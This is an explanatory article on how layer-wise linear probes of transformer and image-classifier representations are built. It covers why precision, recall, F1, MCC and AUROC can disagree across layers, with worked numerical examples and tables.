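# Precision, Recall and F1 for Layer-Wise Probes, and Why Probe Performance Often Peaks in the Middle Layers

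## What a layer-wise probe measures

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label, such as whether a film review is favourable or which part of speech a word is, from a neural network's internal state. Training updates only the probe, not the network. If the probe predicts well on examples outside its training set, the internal state carries the label in a form that a simple classifier can pick out. Researchers often train one probe for each layer and plot the scores against depth to get a layer curve. In transformers, the architecture of today's large language models, this curve often peaks in the intermediate layers and then declines.

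Probing is older than its use on transformers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors, and to a 2016 study of a translation system. The review lists the parts of a probing experiment: an original model, the representation that the model computes at layer l for an input x, a probe that maps this representation to a property, a dataset labelled for that property, and a performance measure. The score depends on all of them. A layer curve varies l and holds the rest constant, so it is much better for comparing layers than for judging any one layer. A single score, such as Belinkov's example of 87.8, can't be judged high or low without something to compare it with.

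### The vectors inside a transformer

A transformer language model splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds another vector to every token's vector. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers, and each vector holds 4,096 numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token position the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

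Each layer contains two modules, attention and feedforward. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, a layer performs two additions on the vector x at one position:

x′ = xₗ₋₁ + attention(xₗ₋₁ at this and all earlier positions)

xₗ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

The attention module takes a weighted sum over the current and earlier positions, and it is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. The feedforward module applies a linear map, a non-linear function and a second linear map to each position separately. Modern models also rescale the vector before each module, a step called layer normalisation. They rescale it once more after the last layer, which *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) calls the "final norm". The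 unembedding matrix then turns the vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

The residual stream vector has the same length at every layer, so a probe of the same size fits at any depth. Before the first layer, a token's vector contains nothing about the surrounding text. The word "bank" has the same embedding whether it refers to a riverbank or a financial institution, so a probe at that depth can only guess from the word itself. Attention then adds information from the context. Elhage and colleagues point out that because layers add to the stream, what one layer writes persists until a later layer writes a vector that cancels it. The additive structure by itself therefore gives no reason to expect a probe's score to fall with depth.

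### Building a layer curve

Suppose the property is sentiment and the data are 2,000 film reviews, each labelled 1 (favourable) or 0 (unfavourable). The experimenter runs each review through the frozen model once and records the residual stream after every layer using hooks, short functions that copy a module's output during the computation. Fitting a probe takes many passes over the data, so saving the vectors to disk avoids rerunning the slow model each time. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) processed about 100 training images a second when running an image classifier and about 6,000 when reading stored features.

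A 200-token review produces 200 vectors at each layer, but the probe takes only one. Pooling reduces the 200 vectors to one. Mean pooling averages them over all positions. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) uses this method throughout its more than 144,000 probe evaluations and excludes padding and special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text, from the average. Last-token pooling keeps only the vector at the final position. This suits language models whose attention runs only backwards, because the last position is the only one that can draw on the whole text. It is also the position from which the model predicts what comes next. In encoder models such as BERT, whose attention runs in both directions, the probe can instead use the vector of a special classification token, CLS, which stands for the whole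 input. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared pooling rules across 25 models and found that the best layer depends on the rule.

The next step is to split the reviews into training and test sets, for example 1,600 and 400. Every layer needs the same split, or differences between layers will partly reflect differences between reviews. The test set is essential because a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can separate any 4,097 points in general position, even if their labels are random. A linear probe on Llama 3 could therefore fit all 1,600 training reviews perfectly at almost any layer, whatever the layer contains, so only the test score is informative.

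The experimenter then fits a separate logistic regression at each layer. For a pooled vector h, the probe computes

p(y = 1 | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The weight vector w has one entry for each dimension of h and defines a direction in that space. The product w·h measures how far h lies along that direction, and the bias b shifts all the scores by the same amount. The sigmoid converts the sum w·h + b into a probability between 0 and 1, so a sum of 0 becomes 0.5 and a sum of 2 becomes about 0.88. A decision threshold then turns the probability into a yes or no. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the probe predicts "favourable" whenever w·h + b is above 0, and the boundary between the two answers is a flat surface perpendicular to w. Raising the threshold to 0.9 means the sum must exceed about 2.2. This moves the boundary toward the favourable side without changing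 its orientation, so the probe predicts "favourable" less often. Lowering b has the same effect on the yes-or-no answers.

Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Alain and Bengio chose linear probes partly because this problem is convex. It has no false minima, so fitting cannot get stuck in one at some layers and not at others. Most recipes add a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. For their vision models, Odonnat and colleagues use an L2 penalty (on the sum of squared weights) at a fixed strength, after standardising every dimension to mean 0 and variance 1. Without standardising, the penalty would fall more heavily on dimensions with a small numerical range, which need large weights to have any influence.

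The last step is to plot the test score against the layer. Studies that compare models of different sizes use relative depth, the layer's position as a percentage of the total, because the same layer number can fall at different depths in different models. The twentieth layer is 71% of the way through the 28 layers of Qwen3 1.7B and 42% of the way through the 48 of Gemma 3 12B. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) fits a logistic regression to the final token's state after each of 18 layers and instead shows the change in accuracy from one layer to the next, so a decline appears as a run of negative values.

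A layer curve shows how well the best flat boundary at each depth, or the best one the fitting procedure could find from the training data, separates the labels on new examples. Every layer gets its own w, so the curve does not track one direction through the network, and the sentiment direction may rotate from layer to layer without lowering the score. The curve also does not show whether the model uses the property. Belinkov stresses that the experimenter trains the probe on an already trained model, and that a label can be easy to read from a representation that plays no part in the model's own predictions.

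### A steady rise in image classifiers

Alain and Bengio gave probes their name and focused their study on comparing layers. They likened probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and they blocked the probes' training signal from flowing back into the network, so that training the probes could not change it. They studied convolutional networks, an older architecture for images, and trained the probes to predict the same classes as the networks.

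The clearest numbers come from ResNet-50, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Alain and Bengio placed a probe after each of its 16 residual blocks. The first probe misclassified 94% of validation images, and the last misclassified 31%. The error rose only once between them, from 76% to 77%.

| Blocks | Channels per block | Error at first block | Error at last block |
|---|---|---|---|
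| 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The probes need to be compared with some care because those at deeper blocks had more features, as the second column shows. Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the image, which gave the last probe eight times as many features as the first. The extra features may explain part of the improvement, such as the drop in error from 0.51 to 0.41 where the number of channels doubles for the last time, but they cannot explain all of it. The error also falls steadily within each group of blocks, where the number of channels is constant, and its only rise occurs where that number doubles. In a second network, Inception v3, Alain and Bengio gave every probe 1,000 randomly chosen features and again found an almost perfectly steady rise in separability.

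A probe's score can rise across layers even in an untrained network. Alain and Bengio probed a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, before training it. Its random layers reduced the probe's test error from 8% to 2%, with most of the gain at the first non-linear function. Some of what a probe picks up therefore comes from passing data through non-linear layers, trained or not. To account for this, several of the studies that Belinkov reviews compare their scores with those from a randomised copy of the model.

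### Why the choice of label matters

The steady rise is fairly easy to explain at the top of the network, where a probe does the same job as the network's own output layer. An image classifier's output layer computes softmax(Wh + b), the multi-class version of the logistic formula, and Alain and Bengio's probes have the same form. Training adjusts the whole network to make the last hidden vector as good an input as possible for a linear classifier of the training labels.

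For the layers below, the argument is weaker. The loss acts directly only on the last layer, and Alain and Bengio describe any separability further down as a by-product. They found its regularity surprising and did not claim to explain it. Parker (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found that examples of the same class generally bunch together more tightly with depth. Most of the reduction in spread within classes happens in the shallower layers, while the angles between class averages keep widening throughout the network. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a geometric law for the falling ratio of within-class to between-class variation, though for networks without non-linear functions, which are far simpler than ResNet-50.

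A controlled comparison by Odonnat and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the label is responsible. They took a vision model already trained on one set of images, probed it layer by layer on a different dataset, then trained the model itself on that dataset and probed it again. Before this extra training, probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers whenever the new images differed substantially from the original ones. Afterwards, it rose towards the final layers. The architecture, data and probe were the same both times, but the network had now learned the labels that the probe predicted.

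A language model under a sentiment probe resembles the first of these conditions. Its final vector feeds a linear map to next-token scores, so training shapes that vector to be linearly separable by next token. A glowing review and a scathing one may both end in a full stop and continue most naturally with "The". The two final vectors at that position should then produce similar scores, and the loss does not require them to fall on opposite sides of a sentiment boundary. Sentiment helps to predict many later words, so a model that tracks it may well keep it readable through the last layer, but the argument that guarantees a good last layer for ResNet-50 does not apply. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found that intermediate layers often outperformed the last one across 32 text-embedding tasks.

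Because a probe's score can rise and fall across layers, both the shape of the curve and the choice of score matter. Alain and Bengio plotted classification error, and Odonnat and colleagues plot accuracy. Both measures count a missed positive and a false alarm equally, so two layers can have the same accuracy even if one mostly misses positives and the other mostly raises false alarms. This leaves open which score to plot and how to interpret a fall in the late layers. The model may have discarded the property or moved it into a form that a linear probe cannot read, or the fall could come from the pooling, the threshold or the fit of the probe.

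## Precision, recall and F1 for a single probe

With a decision threshold set, a probe sorts its test examples into four groups. True positives (TP) are examples with the label that the probe flags, and false negatives (FN) are examples with the label that it doesn't flag. False positives (FP) are examples without the label that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are examples without the label that it doesn't flag. A table of these four counts is called a confusion matrix.

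Take 1,000 texts, 100 of them positive, and run two probes and two constant rules on them.

| | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 60 | 40 | 40 | 860 |
| Probe B | 25 | 5 | 75 | 895 |
| Always "negative" | 0 | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| Always "positive" | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is (TP + TN) / 1,000. It is 92% for both probes, even though Probe A finds 60 of the 100 positives and Probe B finds only 25. Always answering "negative" would score 90%.

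Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of the probe's flags that are correct. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of the real positives that the probe finds. Probe A scores 0.60 on both. Probe B has a precision of 0.83, since 25 of its 30 flags are right, and a recall of 0.25. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its inputs. The ordinary average of Probe B's precision and recall is 0.54, but its F1 is 50/130, or 0.38, compared with 0.60 for Probe A. A probe therefore can't get a high F1 by flagging a few easy cases and missing the rest. This is why *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls the score especially useful when the classes are unequal in size.

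The gap in F1 still doesn't prove that Probe A separates the classes better, because the two rows could come from one probe at two thresholds. If raising Probe A's threshold removed 70 of its flags, 35 of them correct and 35 wrong, its results would match Probe B's row exactly.

### Base rates and thresholds

Recall depends only on the positives, and the false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), only on the negatives. Adding more examples of one class leaves the other class's rate alone. Precision mixes the two classes, so it moves with the base rate π:

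precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

Probe A has a recall of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 4.4%. If half the texts were positive, these rates would give a precision of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.73. If only 1% were positive, precision would be 0.12 and F1 would be 0.20. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, warns against comparing F1 across datasets with different base rates, because changing the base rate in effect changes the metric. Recall is unaffected by the base rate only while the probe stays fixed. A logistic probe retrained on data with rarer positives learns a lower bias b, and its recall at a threshold of 0.5 will usually fall.

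Balanced accuracy averages recall and specificity, which is the share of negatives that the probe labels negative. It needs a threshold but doesn't depend on the base rate. Probe A scores 0.78 and Probe B 0.62, while both constant rules score 0.50.

Other metrics use the probe's scores directly. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 at any base rate. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at the same thresholds, and AUPRC is the area under it. Its chance level is the base rate, which is 0.10 in the example.

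McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, wrote the two areas in a form that makes them easy to compare. Place the threshold at the score of each positive example in turn, and note the false-positive rate there (FPR) and the share of all examples above the threshold. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share above the threshold)

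Because precision divides by the number of examples flagged, false alarms near the top of the ranking lower AUPRC more than those further down. Suppose six examples, from highest score to lowest, are negative, positive, negative, negative, positive, negative. The AUROC is 0.50, and average precision, a common approximation to AUPRC, is 0.45. Swapping either the top two examples or the fourth and fifth raises AUROC to 0.625, but the first swap raises average precision to 0.70 and the second only to 0.50.

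McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between AUPRC and AUROC should depend on which errors matter, not on how rare positives are. Many researchers hold that AUPRC is better when positives are rare, but a search of more than 1.5 million papers found that those making this claim often cite nothing for it or cite papers that don't argue it. By McDermott and colleagues' account, AUPRC suits a user who will act only on the highest scores, while AUROC suits a comparison with no particular use in mind, as in most probing experiments. They also proved that AUPRC can favour improvements in whichever subgroup has more positives, which is a risk for any test set that pools several sources.

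In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues trained linear probes to detect faulty tool calls, the requests that a language model sends to outside software. They divided each AUPRC by the base rate so that a score of 1 means chance for every model. The maximum score still depends on the base rate. It is 10 at a base rate of 10% and 20 at 5%, so a probe can score higher on a model that makes fewer errors.

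A threshold-free score can also be high when the threshold is badly placed. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every probability by 100 would leave AUROC and AUPRC unchanged. A probe with its threshold at 0.5 would then flag nothing.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is a compromise. The experimenter sets the threshold so that, for example, 1% of negatives are falsely flagged, and reports the recall there. The metric still uses a threshold, but the same rule sets it for every probe, and the base rate doesn't affect the result. With 900 negatives, though, 1% is only nine examples, so the result is noisy. Yeats and colleagues instead report the false-positive rate at 90% recall. Van Calster and colleagues object to such fixed minimums in medicine, because the same 90% can require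 very different thresholds in different populations and so doesn't reflect a consistent view of how serious each kind of error is.

| Metric | Needs a threshold | Depends on base rate | Best score without reading the input, at 10% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Yes | 0.90 |
| Precision | Yes | Yes | 0.10 |
| Recall | Yes | No | 1.00 |
| F1 | Yes | Yes | 0.18 |
| Balanced accuracy | Yes | No | 0.50 |
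| AUROC | No | No | 0.50 |
| AUPRC | No | Yes | 0.10 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | Set by rule | No | 0.01 |

### What F1 rewards

The 0.18 for F1 comes from the rule that always answers "positive". Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the base rate π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). That gives 0.18 when 10% of examples are positive, 0.67 at 50% and 0.95 at 90%. A coin toss does worse, with an expected F1 of about 2π / (1 + 2π), or 0.17 at a base rate of 10% and 0.50 at 50%. An F1 of 0.67 is therefore respectable when positives are rare, but on a balanced dataset it is no better than always answering "positive".

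The F1 formula does not include true negatives. If we add 9,000 texts that Probe A correctly labels as negative, its false-positive rate falls from 4.4% to 0.4%, but its F1 stays at 0.60. This makes sense for search engines, where nobody counts the irrelevant documents left out, and much of F1's popularity comes from that field. But an experimenter testing a probe cares as much about how well it rejects negatives as about how well it detects positives.

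F1 also depends on which class the experimenter calls positive. With "negative" as the class of interest, Probe A scores 0.956 and Probe B 0.957, which narrowly reverses their order.

Ferrer's main objection is that F1 rewards flagging as such. Rearranging the formula gives

1 − F1 = (FP + FN) / (number of real positives + number of flags)

Probes A and B make 80 errors each. F1 falls short of 1 by 80/200 for Probe A and 80/130 for Probe B, so the difference in F1 comes entirely from the number of texts they flag. Ferrer's example also has 1,000 items and 100 positives. A classifier that makes 90 errors on it has an F1 of 0.69 if all of them are false alarms, 0.55 if half are, and 0.18 if all are misses. In the last case, the classifier finds ten positives with no false alarms, but its F1 is the same as that of the rule that flags everything.

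Ferrer would replace F1 with expected cost, for which the experimenter assigns a weight to each kind of error. If a miss has weight 2 and a false alarm weight 1, Probe A's errors total 120 and Probe B's 155. Dividing by the total for the better constant rule, here 200 for always answering "negative", gives 0.60 and 0.78, where lower is better and anything above 1 is worse than a constant answer. The ranking depends on the weights. With equal weights both probes score 0.80, and if a false alarm has weight 2 and a miss weight 1, Probe B scores 0.85 and Probe A 1.20. A probing experiment rarely has natural weights, which weakens the case for expected cost as a default, but F1 also involves a trade-off between the two errors, and that trade-off depends on how often the probe flags examples.

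Van Calster and colleagues also criticize F1. They judged 32 metrics on two tests. The first was whether the true probabilities would achieve the best expected score, and the second was whether the metric measures either purely statistical quality or the value of decisions, with misclassification costs properly accounted for. F1 was the only metric to fail both. Their standard comes from clinical use, and accuracy also fails the first test at most thresholds, but the result is still a reason to avoid using F1 as the only score for a probe.

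### Averaging over classes

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so it doesn't depend on which class is called positive. Probe A gets (0.60 + 0.956) / 2 = 0.78 and Probe B gets 0.67. A probe that always answers "negative" gets 0.47, because its F1 is 0.95 on the larger, negative class and 0 on the positive class. Micro-F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes before applying the formula. When every example has exactly one label, each error is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so micro-F1 equals accuracy and has the same weaknesses.

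A second formula is also called macro-F1. It takes the harmonic mean of the mean precision and mean recall across classes. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that this version is never lower than the first and can exceed it by up to 0.5. The two agree only if precision equals recall in every class. Probe A meets that condition and scores 0.78 either way, but Probe B rises from 0.67 to 0.73, which halves the gap between the probes. In an extreme case with two classes, one has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01, and the other has the reverse. Each class has an F1 of 0.02, so the first formula gives 0.02, while the second gives 0.50. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores, as the macro-F1 figures here do.

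*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) surveyed 42 overview papers from SemEval, a yearly language-processing competition. Macro-F1 was the most common metric, but only 24% of the papers gave a formula for their metric and 11% gave a sensible argument for choosing it. One team reported that it had developed its system with one version of macro-F1 while the organisers ranked entries by the other.

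Opitz compares the common metrics on five properties:

- **Monotonicity:** a correct answer never lowers the score, and an error never raises it.
- **Class sensitivity:** the effect of an answer can depend on the class.
- **Decomposability:** the score is an average of one score per class.
- **Prevalence invariance:** changing the sizes of the classes leaves the score alone.
- **Chance correction:** guessing has a known upper limit that depends only on the number of classes.

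Of the five properties, accuracy has only monotonicity. Macro recall, the plain average of each class's recall, has all five, and with two classes it is the same as balanced accuracy. Macro-F1 lacks only prevalence invariance, because precision lacks it. With two classes, the upper limit of macro-F1 for guessing is 0.5, which a guesser reaches by matching the class frequencies. Weighted F1, which weights each class's F1 by class size, has only class sensitivity, and an extra error can raise it.

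Macro recall has all five properties, but it is not always the right choice. In a SemEval task on tweet sentiment, the organisers ranked 37 systems by macro recall. One of the two joint winners found 88% of the tweets in one class but 51% in another. The fifth-placed system had slightly lower macro recall but higher accuracy, and it found between 64% and 70% of the tweets in every class. Opitz argues that someone unsure which classes will turn up in practice could reasonably prefer the fifth-placed system. He advises printing the metric's formula, justifying the choice and reporting more than one number.

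### The Matthews correlation coefficient and its critics

The best-known rival to F1 is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the true labels and the probe's yes-or-no answers:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1. Random guessing scores 0 on average, and a probe that always gives the same answer is assigned 0 by convention. MCC requires a threshold, uses all four counts in the confusion matrix, and stays the same if the positive and negative labels are swapped. Probe A scores 0.56 and Probe B scores 0.43.

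Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, argue that all fields should prefer MCC to F1, because MCC is high only when a classifier does well on both classes. In one example, 91 of 100 patients are ill, and a classifier finds 90 of them but also calls all nine healthy people ill. Its F1 is 0.95 and its MCC is −0.03. The example is fair, though comparing the classifier with a rule that calls everyone ill, which also has an F1 of 0.95, would have exposed the same failure. Their test on real data is more convincing. Of five classifiers of colon tissue, the one with the highest F1 recognised 92% of cancers and 52% of healthy samples, while the one with the highest MCC recognised 85% and 69%. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) goes further and proposes MCC as the standard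 metric for all binary classification.

Ferrer replies that MCC has a quirk much like F1's. With q for the share of examples that the probe flags, it equals

MCC = (recall + specificity − 1) × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))]

The second factor grows as the flags become very rare or very common, whether or not they are correct. On a balanced set of 1,000 items, a classifier with 250 errors split evenly between misses and false alarms has an MCC of 0.50. If all 250 are misses, or all are false alarms, the MCC is 0.58.

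Opitz adds that MCC is not monotonic, and gives a three-class table in which ten more errors raise it from 0.00 to 0.07. This cannot happen with a two-class probe. With two classes, the size of the MCC is the geometric mean of recall + specificity − 1 and precision + negative predictive value − 1. An extra error cannot raise either quantity.

MCC's dependence on the base rate is a more serious drawback for probing. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) notes that this dependence makes MCC harder to compare between datasets than balanced accuracy. If only 1% of the texts were positive, Probe A's MCC would fall from 0.56 to 0.25, even with the same recall and false-positive rate. Vickers, Barrault and colleagues (2023), in *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP*, therefore prefer informedness, which for two classes is recall + specificity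 − 1, the first factor in Ferrer's formula. Informedness is balanced accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0. Vickers and colleagues simulated a model that knew half the answers and guessed the rest. On yes-or-no questions, its accuracy and macro-F1 were about 0.75, while its informedness was 0.5, the share it knew. Its MCC was also about 0.5, so the simulation is stronger evidence against accuracy and macro-F1 than against MCC.

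None of these metrics can correct for wrong labels. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier that was no better than a coin toss but shared the errors in its labels, 30% of which were wrong. Its apparent MCC reached 0.65. When the label errors were unrelated to the classifier's, a good classifier could score close to 0 on very unequal classes. Label errors also made recall, specificity and informedness vary with the base rate. A probe risks an inflated score from shared errors whenever its labels come from a process that relies on surface cues the probe can also read.

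If the labels are sound, the recalls of each class are the most reusable figures to publish. Opitz points out that a reader can use them to estimate precision on another dataset from its expected base rate, but cannot recover recall from a published precision. For example, Probe A's recalls of 0.60 and 0.956 are enough to calculate its precision, F1 and MCC at any base rate.

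## What precision and recall show across layers that accuracy hides

Suppose a probe's scores follow a bell curve in each class. Negative examples score N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and positive examples score N(d, 1). The larger d is, the better the layer separates the classes. If 10% of examples are positive, the threshold with the highest accuracy is the score at which an example is equally likely to be positive or negative:

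t = d/2 + ln(9)/d

The 9 is the ratio of negatives to positives. A well-fitted logistic probe with the usual threshold of 0.5 flags the same examples, so an experimenter who keeps the default settings gets this threshold without choosing it.

Suppose d now falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1 over three layers, with a new probe at each layer. The counts are for 10,000 test examples, 1,000 of them positive.

| | d = 2 | d = 1.5 | d = 1 |
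|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold t | 2.10 | 2.21 | 2.70 |
| True positives | 461 | 237 | 45 |
| False positives | 161 | 120 | 31 |
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 91.2% | 90.1% |
| Recall | 46% | 24% | 4% |
| Precision | 74% | 66% | 59% |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

From the first layer to the last, accuracy falls by 2.9 points while recall falls by 42. Always answering "negative" would score 90%, and a probe's accuracy differs from that by (TP − FP) / 10,000. As d shrinks, the best threshold rises and the probe flags fewer examples, down from 622 to 76. This removes 416 true positives but also 130 false positives, so the probe classifies only 286 fewer of the 10,000 examples correctly. Its lead over always answering "negative" shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.1, but on an axis from 0 to 100% the accuracy curve would look almost flat.

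A small test set makes the dip even easier to miss. With 400 examples, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a reader could reasonably attribute a 2.9-point dip to chance. Recall would be computed from only 40 positives and have a standard error of up to 8 points, but a 42-point fall is far too large to be noise.

### Thresholds and class weights

A recall of 4% makes the last layer look worse than it is, since its AUROC of 0.76 is still well above chance. Much of the fall in recall comes from the rising threshold, and other rules for setting the threshold give different results for the same three layers. Each cell lists the values for d = 2, 1.5 and 1.

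| Threshold rule | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 93.0, 91.2, 90.1 | 46, 24, 4 | 74, 66, 59 | 0.57, 0.35, 0.08 |
| Equal class weights | 84.1, 77.3, 69.1 | 84, 77, 69 | 37, 27, 20 | 0.51, 0.41, 0.31 |
| Highest F1 | 92.1, 88.5, 82.7 | 62, 52, 45 | 60, 44, 28 | 0.61, 0.48, 0.34 |
| 5% of negatives flagged | 91.9, 89.9, 88.1 | 64, 44, 26 | 59, 50, 37 | 0.61, 0.47, 0.30 |

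Equal class weighting counts each positive nine times in the probe's training loss, so that both classes have the same total weight. In this model, it moves the threshold to d/2, halfway between the two averages. Recall then falls by only 15 points, while precision drops by almost half. The same loss of separation would therefore lead an experimenter using default weights to report that the last-layer probe misses nearly every positive, and one using equal weights to report that it produces too many false positives.

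The third rule refits the threshold at each layer to maximize F1. The experimenter has to do this on validation data, because choosing the threshold on the test set would inflate the score. With few positives, the chosen threshold is also noisy, which can add bumps to the curve. The last rule holds the false-positive rate constant, so any change in recall reflects a change in how well the scores separate the classes at that rate.

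### How different losses move the metrics

In the example, all the positives moved together toward the negatives, but a layer can get worse in other ways. Each row below changes one thing about the first layer (d = 2, threshold 2.10), and the threshold stays fixed unless noted. The last column gives the best F1 after refitting the threshold.

| Change | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 | AUROC | F1 after refitting |
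|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 46% | 74% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Threshold rises to 3 | 91.5% | 16% | 93% | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| 5% of negatives score like positives | 91.0% | 46% | 56% | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 40% of positives score like negatives | 91.2% | 28% | 64% | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Average positive score falls to 1 | 89.7% | 14% | 46% | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.34 |

The first three changes leave accuracy between 91.0% and 91.5%, so an accuracy curve could hardly tell them apart.

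When only the threshold changes, precision and recall normally move in opposite directions. F1 can fall by more than half while AUROC stays the same, and refitting the threshold fully restores F1. If both precision and recall fall, the probe's scores have become less informative.

Precision falls while recall stays the same when some negatives start to score like positives. A misplaced threshold cannot explain this, because the probe now produces more false positives for the same number of true positives. AUROC barely changes, since 95% of the negatives still score as before. A nearly level AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a fall in F1 comes from the threshold. Refitting the threshold is a better check, and here it brings F1 back only to 0.54.

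Recall falls with little change in precision when the probe stops recognising some kinds of positive. Precision slips slightly because there are fewer true positives but just as many false positives. It would stay level only if false positives fell in proportion, which happens when the threshold rises and the separation worsens together, as in the first table. If the threshold at the d = 2 layer rose until recall was 4%, precision would reach 98%. At the d = 1 layer, recall is also 4% but precision is only 59%, because the separation is worse.

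Class weighting changes which of these problems is visible. With equal weights, the threshold at the first layer would be 1, with 84% recall and 37% precision. Lookalike negatives would then lower precision only to 33%, because ordinary negatives already cause most of the false alarms. Losing 40% of the positives would cut recall to 57%. Equal weights are therefore useful for finding missed positives, but lookalikes are easier to detect with a stricter threshold.

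### What the errors say about the feature

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used precision and recall in this way for individual neurons. They trained probes for more than 100 features in seven language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, limiting each probe to a few neurons. They ranked neurons by F1 because they cared more about the positive class, and found that the Matthews correlation coefficient gave largely the same results.

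A neuron with high recall and low precision may respond to something broader than the label. For example, one neuron was active on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower. Another neuron was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives. Gurnee and colleagues also explain that a neuron with high recall and low precision may respond to several unrelated things. All the neurons they found for compound words such as "social security" had higher recall than precision and were also active on many unrelated phrases.

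The same reading can apply to a layer curve, with some caution. If precision falls in the late layers while recall holds, the probe may be detecting a broader property. But a probe on the whole residual stream can combine thousands of dimensions, so its errors depend on the training data as well as the layer.

The choice of negatives matters just as much. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for distinguishing the titles of scientific papers from other text. By raw count, though, less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. The F1 hardly reflected these false positives because random negatives contain so few section headings. Gurnee and colleagues similarly warn that a probe for politicians may detect people in general if the negatives are random words, or anything political if the negatives are only other people's names.

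### Precision and recall at every layer

Few layer sweeps appear to report both precision and recall at every layer, and most give a single score. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fits logistic probes at 29 depths and reports accuracy. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) compares layers by validation accuracy, which peaks mostly in the middle layers. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports test accuracy for several labels, including nesting depth from 0 to 10 in a bracket-matching task. If the deepest levels are uncommon in that task, a probe could miss them with little loss of accuracy.

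*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives the full breakdown, though for a three-layer game-playing network rather than a language model. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on an 8 × 8 board. For each square, a linear probe reads the network's 32 numbers for that square at one layer. It predicts which direction the player will next push a box off the square, or "never" if that won't happen again. The test data come from 1,000 games, and Bush and colleagues trained each probe five times from different starting points. A baseline probe reads the raw board instead of the network's numbers.

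| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never": F1 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.963 |
| "Up": recall | 0.809 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.000 |
| "Up": precision | 0.797 | 0.905 | 0.856 | 1.000 |
| "Left": recall | 0.894 | 0.930 | 0.798 | 0.000 |
| "Left": precision | 0.897 | 0.919 | 0.814 | 1.000 |
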